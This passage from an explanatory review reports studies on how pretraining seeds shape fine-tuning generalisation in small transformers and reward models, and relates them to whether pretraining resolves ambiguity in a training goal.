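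Models pretrained on the same data can also generalise differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on combinations of cities from different parts. Final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised well. The fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect than the pretraining seed.

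Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. Training two poor models to match a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy on new combinations to 27% and 28%, while training one to match the good model's outputs left its accuracy at 7%. These models are tiny and the task is artificial, but Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also depended strongly on the pretraining seed.

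The evidence supports Shah's view for cases where training leaves the goal open. Pretraining does not remove that ambiguity, but it makes some interpretations of the goal much more likely than others, and these are often the sensible ones. It is unclear how often this is true for the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein's study included a model with 671 billion parameters, but with only two fine-tuning seeds and one pretraining run, so it cannot show how much another pretraining run would have changed the result.
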